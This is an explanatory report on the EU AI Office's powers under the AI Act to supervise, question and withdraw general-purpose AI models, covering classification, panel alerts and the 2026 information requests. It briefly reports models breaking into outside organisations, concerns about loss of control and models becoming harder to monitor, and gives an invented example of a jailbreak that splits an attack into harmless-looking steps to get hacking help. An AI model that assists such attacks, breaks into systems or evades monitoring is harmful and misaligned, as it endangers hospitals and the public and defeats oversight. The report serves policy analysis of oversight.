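# The EU AI Office's powers to restrict, withdraw or recall general-purpose AI models

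## What the AI Act requires of model developers and who enforces it

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of it covers AI systems, which are working products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Chapter V covers the large models that companies use to build those products. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce Chapter V through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents from a model's developer, evaluate the model, require the developer to reduce a risk, take the model off the EU market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The first formal requests for information went out in August 2026. On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission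 was preparing formal proceedings against two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Developers assess the risks of their own models under Chapter V and need no official approval before release. If a developer gets that assessment wrong or reports it incompletely, the Commission's powers are the main official means of discovering the problem and acting on it.

### Which models fall under the rules

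The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", performs many distinct tasks competently and can go into a variety of products. This definition is reproduced in *Article 55*, part of an annotated edition of the law by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Large models that generate text or images are typical examples. A model becomes an AI system only with further components, such as a user interface, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions.

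The duties fall on the provider. The Act, as shown with its 2026 changes in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a provider as any company or other body that develops a model, or commissions one, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means first supplying it there in the course of business, whether paid or free. The duties apply wherever the provider is based. The Act does not cover research, testing or development before that first supply, except for testing in real-world conditions.

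A company that only builds its model into its own product, and never sells the model separately, still counts as placing the model on the market once the product goes on sale in the EU. The Future of Life Institute argues that the same could hold for a developer that supplies its model only outside Europe, if a customer then builds it into a product sold in the EU. One of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) supports this reading, but it has not yet been confirmed in practice. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines states that a company does not automatically take on a provider's full duties by modifying or fine-tuning someone else's model.

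The heaviest duties apply only to models with systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and can spread at scale. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of their actual or foreseeable effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* gives the Commission's list of concrete dangers, which includes incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, cyberattacks, the manipulation of people, violations of fundamental rights and humans losing control of the AI.

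According to the consolidated law on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model can enter this class if evaluation with suitable technical tools and benchmarks shows that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make this decision on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal, reasoned warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office. The criteria the Commission mentions for such a decision include evaluations of the model's capabilities, its number of users, its scalability and its access to tools.

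In practice, a model's classification depends largely on how much computation was used to train it. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when that total exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Training computation is at best a rough guide to danger, but a developer can work it out from the training plan before anyone has tested the model. The Commission can amend the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make it out of date.

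Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest within two weeks after the model meets the condition for systemic-risk classification or the provider learns that it will. The two-week period can therefore start before training has finished. The provider may argue with its notification that the model should not be classified this way, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The process ordinarily begins with the provider's notification, but if the provider does not notify the Commission and the Commission learns of the model some other way, it may designate the model itself.

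### The duties and who judges them

Article 53 of the AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models four basic duties. A provider must keep up-to-date technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers outside the EU must, in addition, appoint a representative inside it. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative, unless the model poses systemic risk.

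Providers must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office "upon request", so a provider can fully meet this duty without the Office having read it.

Article 55 adds further duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
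- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they arise from developing the model, releasing it or using it;
- track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The duty to report incidents covers only serious ones, which the Act defines by their result: a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. On that wording, a near miss does not count, so incident reports are a poor source of information for the AI Office about harm that was narrowly avoided.

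All four duties leave the provider to run the tests, interpret the results, choose the safeguards and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Article 55 sets no level of risk above which a model must stay off the market. Nothing in Chapter V requires the provider to wait for the Commission's response before releasing a model. The notification described above only informs the Commission that a model exists or soon will.

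The Act is stricter with some AI systems in its "high-risk" category, which an outside body must assess before they go on sale. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, the AI Office is responsible for those assessments where it supervises the system. The office can therefore be required to check a system before release without being required to check the model inside it.

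### What signing the Code of Practice does

Duties like "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" are broad, so a provider needs a way to show that it has met them. The main way is to follow the voluntary 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Articles 53 and 55 allow a provider to rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a European technical standard that the Commission has requested) is available. A provider that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

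Signing a code of practice gives a provider less legal protection than meeting a harmonised standard. A provider that meets a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities initially assume it complies with the requirements the standard covers. A recital in the Digital Omnibus states that codes of practice have limited legal effect and confer no such presumption.

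The practical benefit of signing the Code is lighter supervision. The Future of Life Institute cites the Commission's guidelines, which say that the Commission will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code and that signatories will "benefit from increased trust". This saves effort for both sides, but a danger that the Code covers badly may get little attention at the companies that signed. The institute concludes that outsiders who can alert the Commission to a problem may therefore prove important.

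Most of the large developers are in. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories that Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names, and shortly before August 2026 the Commission put the share at "most of the relevant providers". OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies in Bloomberg's December report, are both on Lawfare's list, so a signature evidently does not rule out formal proceedings. (A different code, on marking AI-generated content, had more than 180 signatories in August 2026. It has nothing to do with systemic risk.)

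### The Commission and its AI Office

EU countries and the Commission share enforcement of the AI Act as a whole. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, calls this a hybrid model. For general-purpose models, however, Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V" and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office (text at ai-act-law.eu). National market surveillance authorities, which police products in each country, may ask the Commission to use its powers when they need help with their own tasks.

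Recital 162 of the AI Act justifies enforcement by the European Commission as the best use of centralised expertise. Few national authorities could assemble a team able to test the most capable models, and 27 national teams would compete for the same people.

The AI Office is part of the Commission and has no separate legal existence. The Act defines it as a function of the Commission, and every reference in the Act to the AI Office means the Commission. The office's staff read the documents, talk to providers and run the investigations, but the Commission makes the binding decisions, including decisions to fine developers.

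The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office sole charge of AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement. For these systems, the office can now enter a company's business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, seal rooms, and impose daily penalty payments until the company complies. These new powers apply only to systems. If one company makes both a chatbot and the model behind it, the AI Office supervises both but can use its inspection powers only for the chatbot. The Omnibus also provides for the office to have "adequate resources", subject to the EU's ordinary budget procedure.

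### The timetable and the 2026 amendments

Providers have had to comply with Chapter V since 2 August 2025 for any model placed on the EU market on or after that day. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. During that first year, its AI Office collected information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them about how they assess and mitigate systemic risks. For models already on the market before 2 August 2025, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the law firm Wilson Sonsini advises them to establish which of their models are subject to enforcement now, and to document why. Because the large developers replace their leading models quickly, the extra time probably matters most for older models that remain on sale.

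Dialogue remains the AI Office's "first tool of choice" now that its formal powers have taken effect, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The Office expects to continue the talks and perhaps intensify them, and it may use its formal powers where dialogue is not sufficient.

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, just before the AI Office's powers over general-purpose AI models took effect. It had been published in the EU's Official Journal three days earlier, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. It is best known for delaying the main rules for high-risk AI systems, which now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. It did not delay the rules for general-purpose models.

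The Omnibus does not change the Commission's supervisory powers over model providers in Articles 88 to 94 or the fines in Article 101. Its list of amendments skips from Article 77 to Article 95, and from Article 99 to Article 111. The duties in Articles 51 to 55 and the dates for models also remain as they were in 2024.

Before the Omnibus, the Commission could approve a code of practice through an implementing act. It now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. Articles 53 and 55 still refer to an "approved" code, which looks like an oversight. The leftover wording should make little difference, because a recital in the Omnibus states that providers should be able to rely on codes the Commission has assessed as adequate.

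### Acting after release

Lawyers call this kind of supervision ex post control, meaning that an authority can act on a product without having approved it first. For example, a consumer-safety authority can order the recall of a toaster that no official examined before it went on sale. Under the contrasting principle, affirmative safety, a developer must show that its product is safe before proceeding, and the regulator does not have to show that it is dangerous. A drug company, for instance, must convince a medicines agency with trial results before selling a new medicine.

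Chapter V relies on controlling models after they reach the market. It includes a small element of affirmative safety, because a provider that does not follow the Code must demonstrate that its own methods meet the legal duties, but the model can already be on the market while the Commission considers the demonstration. Whether developers should carry more of the burden of proof is disputed.

From mildest to most severe, the Commission's formal powers over a model and its provider are roughly these:

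- request for information
- evaluation of the model
- measures to comply or to mitigate a risk
- fine
- restriction
- withdrawal
- recall

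## Complaints, whistleblowers and alerts from the scientific panel

The AI Office does not examine models before release, so it needs other ways to find out that a provider may be breaking the rules or that a model has become dangerous. It can monitor the market itself or hear from companies that build on a model, national authorities, members of the public, people who work for the provider, the provider itself and the scientific panel. Of these, only the panel's formal warning, called a qualified alert, requires the AI Office to reach a decision by a fixed deadline.

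### Monitoring and complaints

Article 89 of the AI Act, in the text at ai-act-law.eu, lets the AI Office take "the necessary actions" to monitor whether model providers comply with the Act, including whether they keep to approved codes of practice. It doesn't specify a method, so staff can presumably read providers' safety reports, follow outside research and try a model as any customer would. Recital 162 allows them to open an investigation based on what they find. Staff numbers are more likely to limit this monitoring than the wording of the Act. According to the title of Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, 40 people there work on AI safety, which is not many to follow every release by every large developer.

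A national market surveillance authority might ask for an investigation if, for example, it traces a fault in a recruitment program to the model inside it. The authority can also ask for the scientific panel's help with its own case. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and must give reasons if it refuses.

Companies that build an AI system on someone else's model, which the Act calls downstream providers, have a right to complain about the model's provider. According to the European Commission's page *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), dated 31 July, the complainant must explain why it counts as a downstream provider, set out the facts and the rules it believes the provider broke, and email a signed form. The complaint can concern any of the duties in Articles 53 to 55, from missing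 documentation to poor handling of systemic risk. The Commission commits to examining complaints but sets no deadline.

These companies run a model at scale on real tasks, so they may notice early that it behaves differently from its documentation. But they also have good reason to keep quiet. A complaint carries the name of the company that files it, and PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that the Commission keeps the file for ten years after closing it and that the accused provider can read it when preparing its defence. Few small firms will want to file a complaint against a supplier they cannot easily replace.

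Any person or organisation can use a separate complaints tool, even without a professional connection to the provider, according to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. The tool covers only AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, and the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page expressly excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55. An independent researcher who thinks a provider has badly misjudged its model's risks therefore has no formal way to complain about the model. If the provider also builds a chatbot on that model, the researcher can complain about the chatbot, and the AI Office will at least read the complaint.

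Providers must report serious incidents themselves. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this duty covered the July 2026 incident that OpenAI disclosed to the AI Office but may not cover future incidents.

### Whistleblowers

The Commission launched its whistleblower tool at the end of November 2025, eight months before it could enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models. Employees, former employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it, according to Pingen (2026) in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They can report anonymously in any official EU language and attach documents. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* includes a secure inbox through which the AI Office can ask anonymous whistleblowers follow-up questions.

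Whistleblowing is the outside channel best suited to catching a false self-assessment, because it can reveal facts that the provider has not published and does not want to hand over. For example, an employee might know that a team ran a dangerous-capability test, disliked the result and left it out of the safety report, which the other outside channels are unlikely to reveal.

Legal protection against retaliation has applied since 2 August 2026 under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). This protection is of doubtful help to an engineer whose contract and employer are both in California, for whom the anonymity is probably worth more.

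### Who sits on the scientific panel

The European Commission appoints the scientific panel's 60 members, the most the rules allow, for renewable two-year terms. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists them. Most are academics, and the rest come from public bodies, independent research organisations and civil society. The members include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair.

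The European Commission set the detailed rules for the panel in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). No country may have more than three nationals on the panel, and each EU country should have at least one if a suitable candidate applies. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of EU countries, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. In *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, blamed the member states for these quotas and doubted that a country as small as Malta or Cyprus would have an expert ready for the job. Zenner wanted people with a record of testing advanced models independently of the companies that make them.

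During their term, panel members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". This qualification leaves the Commission some judgment, and without it the rule would cover even a chatbot subscription. The rule does not exclude former employees of providers. Members must also declare any interest that others could reasonably see as a conflict, including relevant circumstances of close family, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations.

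Strict independence rules can exclude some of the people who know most about unreleased models, because they gained that knowledge when a developer paid them to attack one. Zenner accepted that the best experts often have industry ties through research grants or testing contracts, and thought this tolerable as long as enough members had none and the panel was impartial as a group. The Commission's rule instead applies to each member individually.

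### The two grounds for an alert

The panel may send the AI Office a qualified alert when it has "reason to suspect" one of two things, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 90* page:

- that a general-purpose model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level";
- that a model meets the conditions in Article 51 for classification as a model with systemic risk.

Suspicion is a low standard, and the panel does not have to prove that anyone broke the law. But an alert about a concrete risk must be detailed enough to identify a risk from a particular model, so a general worry that models are getting better at hacking would not qualify. The panel can use this ground for any general-purpose model, including one that nobody has classified as posing systemic risk.

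An alert about classification is mainly useful for models below the 10^25 training threshold. If the Commission agrees with the panel and designates the model, the provider takes on the heavier duties in Article 55.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) shows what the argument for such an alert might look like. It argues that ESM3, a biology model used in designing proteins, meets or exceeds many of the criteria that the Act associates with systemic risk. But only a general-purpose model can be classified as having systemic risk, and the Act does not explain whether a model of biology rather than human language can display the "significant generality" that the definition of a general-purpose model requires. A panel worried about such a model would have to show that it is general-purpose before the evidence of danger would matter.

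How much the panel would need to show is also disputed. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reads Article 51 as also requiring that the model pose a systemic risk, which the Act defines separately. On that reading, benchmark scores alone would not support a designation, and the panel would also need evidence about likely effects in the EU.

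Every alert must name a point of contact at the provider, describe the relevant facts and explain why the panel is raising the matter. It must also include any other information the panel considers relevant, which may include information the panel gathered itself.

### How the panel adopts an alert

Members of the scientific panel may decide "at any time" to prepare an alert, without an assignment from the European Commission. The Commission's implementing regulation sets no minimum number of proposers, so in principle one member can start drafting.

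Sending an alert requires the support of a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 on a panel of 60. Because the majority is of all members, not voting has the same effect as voting against. The panel can soften this in its rules of procedure, which may allow a silence procedure where members who raise no objection count as agreeing. The Commission requires a majority because an alert can have serious consequences for the provider.

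Members of the scientific panel are not paid for alerts they start themselves. They receive a fee for tasks that the AI Office requests and the Commission appoints them to carry out. A good alert could easily take weeks of testing and writing, and the people able to do it have other jobs. The panel also has no deadline at this stage, so a draft can stall.

### What the AI Office must do with an alert

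The AI Office must evaluate the alert and, within two weeks of receiving a complete one, decide whether to launch a measure under Articles 91 to 93. Those articles contain the Commission's formal powers, from information requests to recalls, except for fines. Before launching a measure, the Office must inform the AI Board, made up of member-state representatives. The panel's secretariat then appoints a rapporteur (the member who leads a task) and two contributors to advise the Commission. If the Office decides against any measure, it must close the alert.

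The word "complete" weakens the deadline, because the two weeks start only once the alert is complete. The AI Office can ask for more information at any time before it decides, and the alert then does not count as complete until the answer arrives. The regulation does not limit how often the Office can do this.

The AI Office also doesn't have to act on an alert, because Article 90 says that the Commission "may" use its powers after receiving one. The implementing regulation does not require the Office to tell the panel why it closed an alert. This looks odd because the same regulation requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses to help a national authority or refuses the panel's request for documents. The Office must also report regularly to the Board on the panel's document requests, but not on the alerts it closes.

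The public might not learn of an alert either. The regulation's list of what the secretariat must publish does not expressly include alerts. It does include opinions and recommendations that the panel gives in carrying out its tasks, and since alerting the AI Office is one of those tasks, someone could argue that an alert counts. Even then, the secretariat could withhold confidential business information, trade secrets and anything concerning the EU's "strategic interests".

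If an alert about classification led the Commission to designate a model straight away, the AI Office would, on a literal reading, have to close the alert, because designation is not among the measures in Articles 91 to 93. This would matter little to the provider, who would have the new duties anyway, but as a result the number of closed alerts would be a poor measure of how often the Office ignores the panel.

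### Asking the Commission for documents

Under Article 91(3), the panel can submit a reasoned request to the Commission, which may then send the provider a formal request for information (European Commission, *Article 91* page). The panel cannot demand anything from a provider directly.

A rapporteur must make the request, with authorisation from at least one third of the panel's members (20 of 60). The rapporteur must show that the task requires the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete request to approve or refuse it, weighing the need for the information against the provider's trade secrets.

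If the request succeeds, only the rapporteur and the contributors can see the documents, and only for a limited time. The rapporteur must first promise to use them for the stated purpose and explain how they will stay confidential. The AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk.

These rules create two problems for alerts. First, under the regulation, the rapporteur is appointed by the Commission or the secretariat, which the AI Office jointly provides. Members who start an alert on their own initiative may therefore have nobody entitled to ask for documents until the institution they want to alert appoints someone. Second, because of the confidentiality rule, if there were one rapporteur and two contributors, at least 28 of the 31 members needed for a majority would have to vote without seeing the provider's documents. They would have to rely on whatever their three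 colleagues could properly tell them.

### What evidence an alert can rest on

Panel membership does not give members a right of access to any model. The Commission can choose to appoint individual members to help evaluate one, but for their own alerts, members have to rely mostly on information an informed outsider can get.

The best evidence of this kind is a test of the released model. If a panel member with an ordinary account can get working instructions for an attack, so can other people, and the provider cannot easily dismiss the result as artificial. Such a test shows much less about a model that the provider uses only internally, or about what the public model could do without its safeguards.

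Panel members can also study what the provider publishes. A specialist may see that a test was too easy, that the provider stopped it early, or that the results do not support the stated conclusion. But this material is the provider's own account of its self-assessment, so the panel will usually miss any result the provider left out.

If at least three panel members ask, the chair may also have the secretariat organise a hearing to gather evidence for an alert. The Commission publishes who took part and what the hearing concluded, so hearings are a reasonable way to consult academics but poorly suited to employees who are nervous about being named. Whistleblowers' reports go to the AI Office, and the implementing regulation contains no procedure for passing them to the panel.

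So the panel is best placed to warn about released models that misbehave in ways an outsider can reproduce. The provider's own assessment most needs a check when only the provider has seen the evidence, but the panel is least able to warn in those cases.

### An invented alert

Suppose a panel member who studies cyber risk buys ordinary access to a new model. She splits an attack into harmless-looking steps, and the model helps her break into a test copy of a records program that hospitals in several EU countries use. The provider claims in its safety report that its safeguards prevent this. She repeats the experiment 20 times and succeeds in 14.

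A panel member drafts an alert about a concrete risk. Some colleagues object that a skilled hacker could do the same without the model, so she runs the steps on an older model, which fails every time. Others want to see the provider's internal tests. But an alert that she began herself has no rapporteur, and waiting for one to be appointed and then for the documents could take months. The panel decides to go ahead on the outside evidence, and 34 members vote in favour.

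On the tenth day after receiving the alert, the AI Office asks her whether the attack still works, because the provider has just updated its safeguards. Five days later she reports that it now succeeds 6 times out of 20. The alert is complete only at this point, so the Office has two more weeks to decide. Its decision can come as late as the 29th day, and customers can use the model throughout.

The Office might inform the Board and have the Commission demand the provider's test results and its reasons for thinking the safeguards adequate. It might evaluate the model first. Or it might conclude that the provider is already fixing the problem and close the alert without explanation. The panel could then gather better evidence and vote on a new alert. Even if the Office does act, it will only have started an inquiry by the end of the month, and the model will not yet have changed.

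### The panel's record in 2026

In July 2025, the Commission planned to rely on alerts from the scientific panel during the year before its enforcement powers began, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*. Applications for the panel closed that September, but the Commission did not announce the members until 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), so there was no panel to send alerts for ten of the twelve months before those powers began.

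On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology policy. It covered incidents in which developers had lost control of models, how well people can still monitor advanced models, and AI that improves itself. The second regular meeting, on 23 November, was the panel's first in person. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons-related risks and loss of control.

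No qualified alert is on public record as of early December 2026. This suggests, but does not prove, that the panel has sent none, because the AI Office can receive and close an alert without publishing it. The panel has influenced enforcement less formally by contributing questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic between the October and November meetings. It needed the AI Office's cooperation to do this, whereas an alert is meant to work without it.

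## Requests for documents and information

Much of the evidence about a model's risks is in its developer's files, where customers, researchers and the scientific panel cannot see it. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand any of this evidence that is necessary for assessing whether the provider complies with the Act. It does not have to suspect a breach first, so this is the easiest of its formal powers to use.

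### Informal talks and structured dialogue

The AI Office usually begins with informal compliance dialogues, which the European Commission describes as a way to assess compliance and clarify questions. These talks depend heavily on the company's goodwill, because leaving a question unanswered in them does not count as failing to comply with a formal request.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reported an official's complaint that larger providers had hesitated to share information, even the summary of training data that the Act already required, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming. This is one official's account from before August 2026, when the Commission could not yet enforce anything. Providers may cooperate more now that the Commission can follow an informal request with a formal demand. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen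 had said beforehand that requests for information would "become mandatory" in August, as Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe.

A structured dialogue is an optional step between informal talks and a formal request. Under the Act, the AI Office may open one before the Commission requests documents or information, demands access to a model, or orders a provider to take measures. Article 91 has no rules on how long the dialogue should last or what it should cover.

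A structured dialogue before a formal request can help staff learn which tests a provider ran, what it calls them and which team keeps the results, so that the Commission can ask for those documents by name. But the dialogue takes time and gives the provider advance notice of the request. It is also unclear whether a provider could be fined for a misleading statement made in the dialogue, because Article 91 mentions fines only in connection with formal requests.

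Unlike an ordinary meeting, an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the period in which the Commission can fine a provider for a breach. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, that period is five years from the day the breach ends. A request for information also restarts it. The total cannot exceed ten years, excluding time spent in court. For example, if a breach ended in March 2027, a request sent in January 2032 would give the Commission until January 2037, and no later request could extend the period beyond March 2037.

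### What the Commission can demand

Article 91, in the text on the European Commission's website, covers two kinds of material. The first is the documentation that the provider had to draw up under Articles 53 and 55, such as its technical documentation and its records of evaluations and serious incidents. A provider can hardly object that such a request is burdensome, since it should already have the documents. If it cannot produce them, that suggests it may not have met its obligations under those articles.

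The Commission can also request "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. This could include raw test results, internal guidelines for deciding whether to release a model, or an explanation written specially for the Commission. Compliance here means compliance with the whole Act, so the Commission could also ask a company how much computation it used to train a model it never notified the Commission about.

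The request itself must contain:

- its legal basis and purpose;
- the information required;
- the deadline;
- the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The stated purpose gives the provider some protection, because the provider can check each question against it and object to any that seem unnecessary. Having to state a purpose also forces the Commission to decide what it is trying to find out. A request for "everything about safety" would be hard to justify and would produce more material than the AI Office could easily review.

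Article 91 lets the Commission demand records only from the provider, not from the cloud company that rented out the computers, the contractor that tested the model or a customer that noticed a fault. This is a significant gap, because the cloud company's bills could be a good independent check on the provider's figure for training computation. The Commission can still ask these companies to help voluntarily.

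### Who answers, and by when

The provider must supply the information itself or through its representative in the EU. For a company, the duty falls on the people legally authorised to represent it. Lawyers may send the answers on its behalf, but the company remains fully responsible, and can be fined, if the answers are wrong or incomplete.

When the AI Office requests information about an experiment, a lawyer may write the answer instead of the engineer who ran it. Article 91 does not let the Office question the engineer, and the Office's new inspection powers do not cover models. The Office can ask for the engineer's original notes if it knows or guesses that they exist.

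The Commission sets the deadline for answering a request for information, taking into account the interests of everyone concerned and the need to keep the investigation moving. Its implementing regulation, which took effect on 10 August 2026, sets no minimum response time for these requests, although it guarantees providers at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings in a case that could lead to a fine. A provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes. The Commission then considers whether the reasons are good enough and whether the delay would harm its investigation.

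Providers send their answers to the Commission digitally, with a qualified electronic signature (the type with the strongest legal status in the EU). Answers count as received on the day the Commission sends an acknowledgement, so uploading them an hour before the deadline is risky. A file counts as not received if it will not open or the Commission cannot verify its signature, although the provider gets a chance to fix the problem.

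The regulation also has a rule for information shared in real time through an API, an interface that lets programs exchange data. The Commission decides how the sharing works and how long it lasts. This suggests that the Commission could request not only documents but also a live feed, perhaps of how often a model's safeguards block a user.

### "Simple" requests

The first letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative.

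The title could mislead a company that knows EU competition law. Under that law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a false or misleading reply. The Commission has to adopt a formal decision to compel an answer.

Article 91 provides for only one kind of request, and the provider "shall supply the information requested". The implementing regulation has detailed rules for decisions that require access to a model, but no equivalent for documents. A provider that treated a simple request as optional would therefore be taking a considerable risk.

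Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and that the company then risks a fine for failing to reply. The Act does not seem to require a second request, because Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request, without specifying that it must be a repeated one. Sending a second request would make a fine easier to defend as fair, but it would also give an uncooperative company a second deadline.

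### The first round

Mätzler dates the first letters to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's powers took effect. This fits Euractiv's interview of 26 August, in which Virkkunen said the Commission had used the powers for the first time that week. Forkast gives the date as 29 August, but the press had already reported on the letters by then.

The Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received requests, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). It did not name them, but a spokesman told Borak (2026) that they were in the United States, Europe and Asia (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

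Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said there were two sets of questions, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency (Agence Europe, cited in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It is less clear how many companies received each set. Euractiv reports that more than 30 received the copyright questions, but says only that "some" developers of the most advanced models were asked about safety. AFP and Borak give the same figure for the whole round. These accounts could both be right if nearly all the companies were asked about copyright and a smaller group was also asked about safety. Mätzler's account is consistent with this, since it says that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

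Virkkunen described the safety questions in the Euractiv interview and in two speeches, to the scientific panel on 9 October and in Dublin on 14 October. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports both speeches. Together with the copyright questions, they cover four subjects:

- **Security.** The Commission asked how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither a person nor an AI can steal a model. It also asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.
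- **External evaluation.** It wanted to know how much access developers give to outside evaluators and what they do with safety recommendations from outside.
- **Monitoring of use.** It asked how developers keep track of what people do with a model after release.
- **Copyright.** It asked companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. The recipients included developers that had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered informal questions.

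As Virkkunen described them, the safety questions are much more about how a company works than about what a particular model can do. This is a sensible way to begin with many companies at once, because the AI Office can compare their answers. If most developers give outside evaluators a month with a model and one gives them three days, the Office has a good reason to ask that developer why. But a company can have excellent procedures on paper and still release a dangerous model.

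### Whether OpenAI and Anthropic were included

The August letters went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, according to the Agence Europe report that Cornelißen relays. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to every provider because it had been in close dialogue with some for months. By mid-September, the Commission had not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request.

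The Commission confirmed in October that it had formally asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. In an interview reported in Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), Virkkunen named both companies and said that several Chinese firms had also received formal requests. The two American companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin.

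It is unclear when OpenAI and Anthropic received their requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the requests in October and links them to incidents that summer in which the companies' models broke into outside organisations. That would explain why the Commission was so guarded in September. However, Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, a description that fits both companies. A list of recipients would settle the question, but the Commission has not published one.

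In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information, according to a report by the news site Rapporteur summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. By early December both companies had replied, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission was still assessing the replies and had so far "only sent requests for information".

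If OpenAI and Anthropic did receive their first formal requests in October, then two of the companies with the most capable models answered informally for the first two months of enforcement, while smaller companies had to answer under threat of a fine. This follows from the AI Office's policy of using dialogue first, which is reasonable if companies are candid, but its assessment of the voluntary documents suggests that these two had not told it enough.

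### What the answers can show

Requesting documents is a good way for the Commission to find out whether a provider has done a self-assessment. A provider that never assessed the risk of cyberattacks will find it hard to invent a convincing assessment in a few weeks, with test results, dates and the names of the people who approved it. If it tries, it risks a fine for misleading the Commission on top of any fine for the missing assessment.

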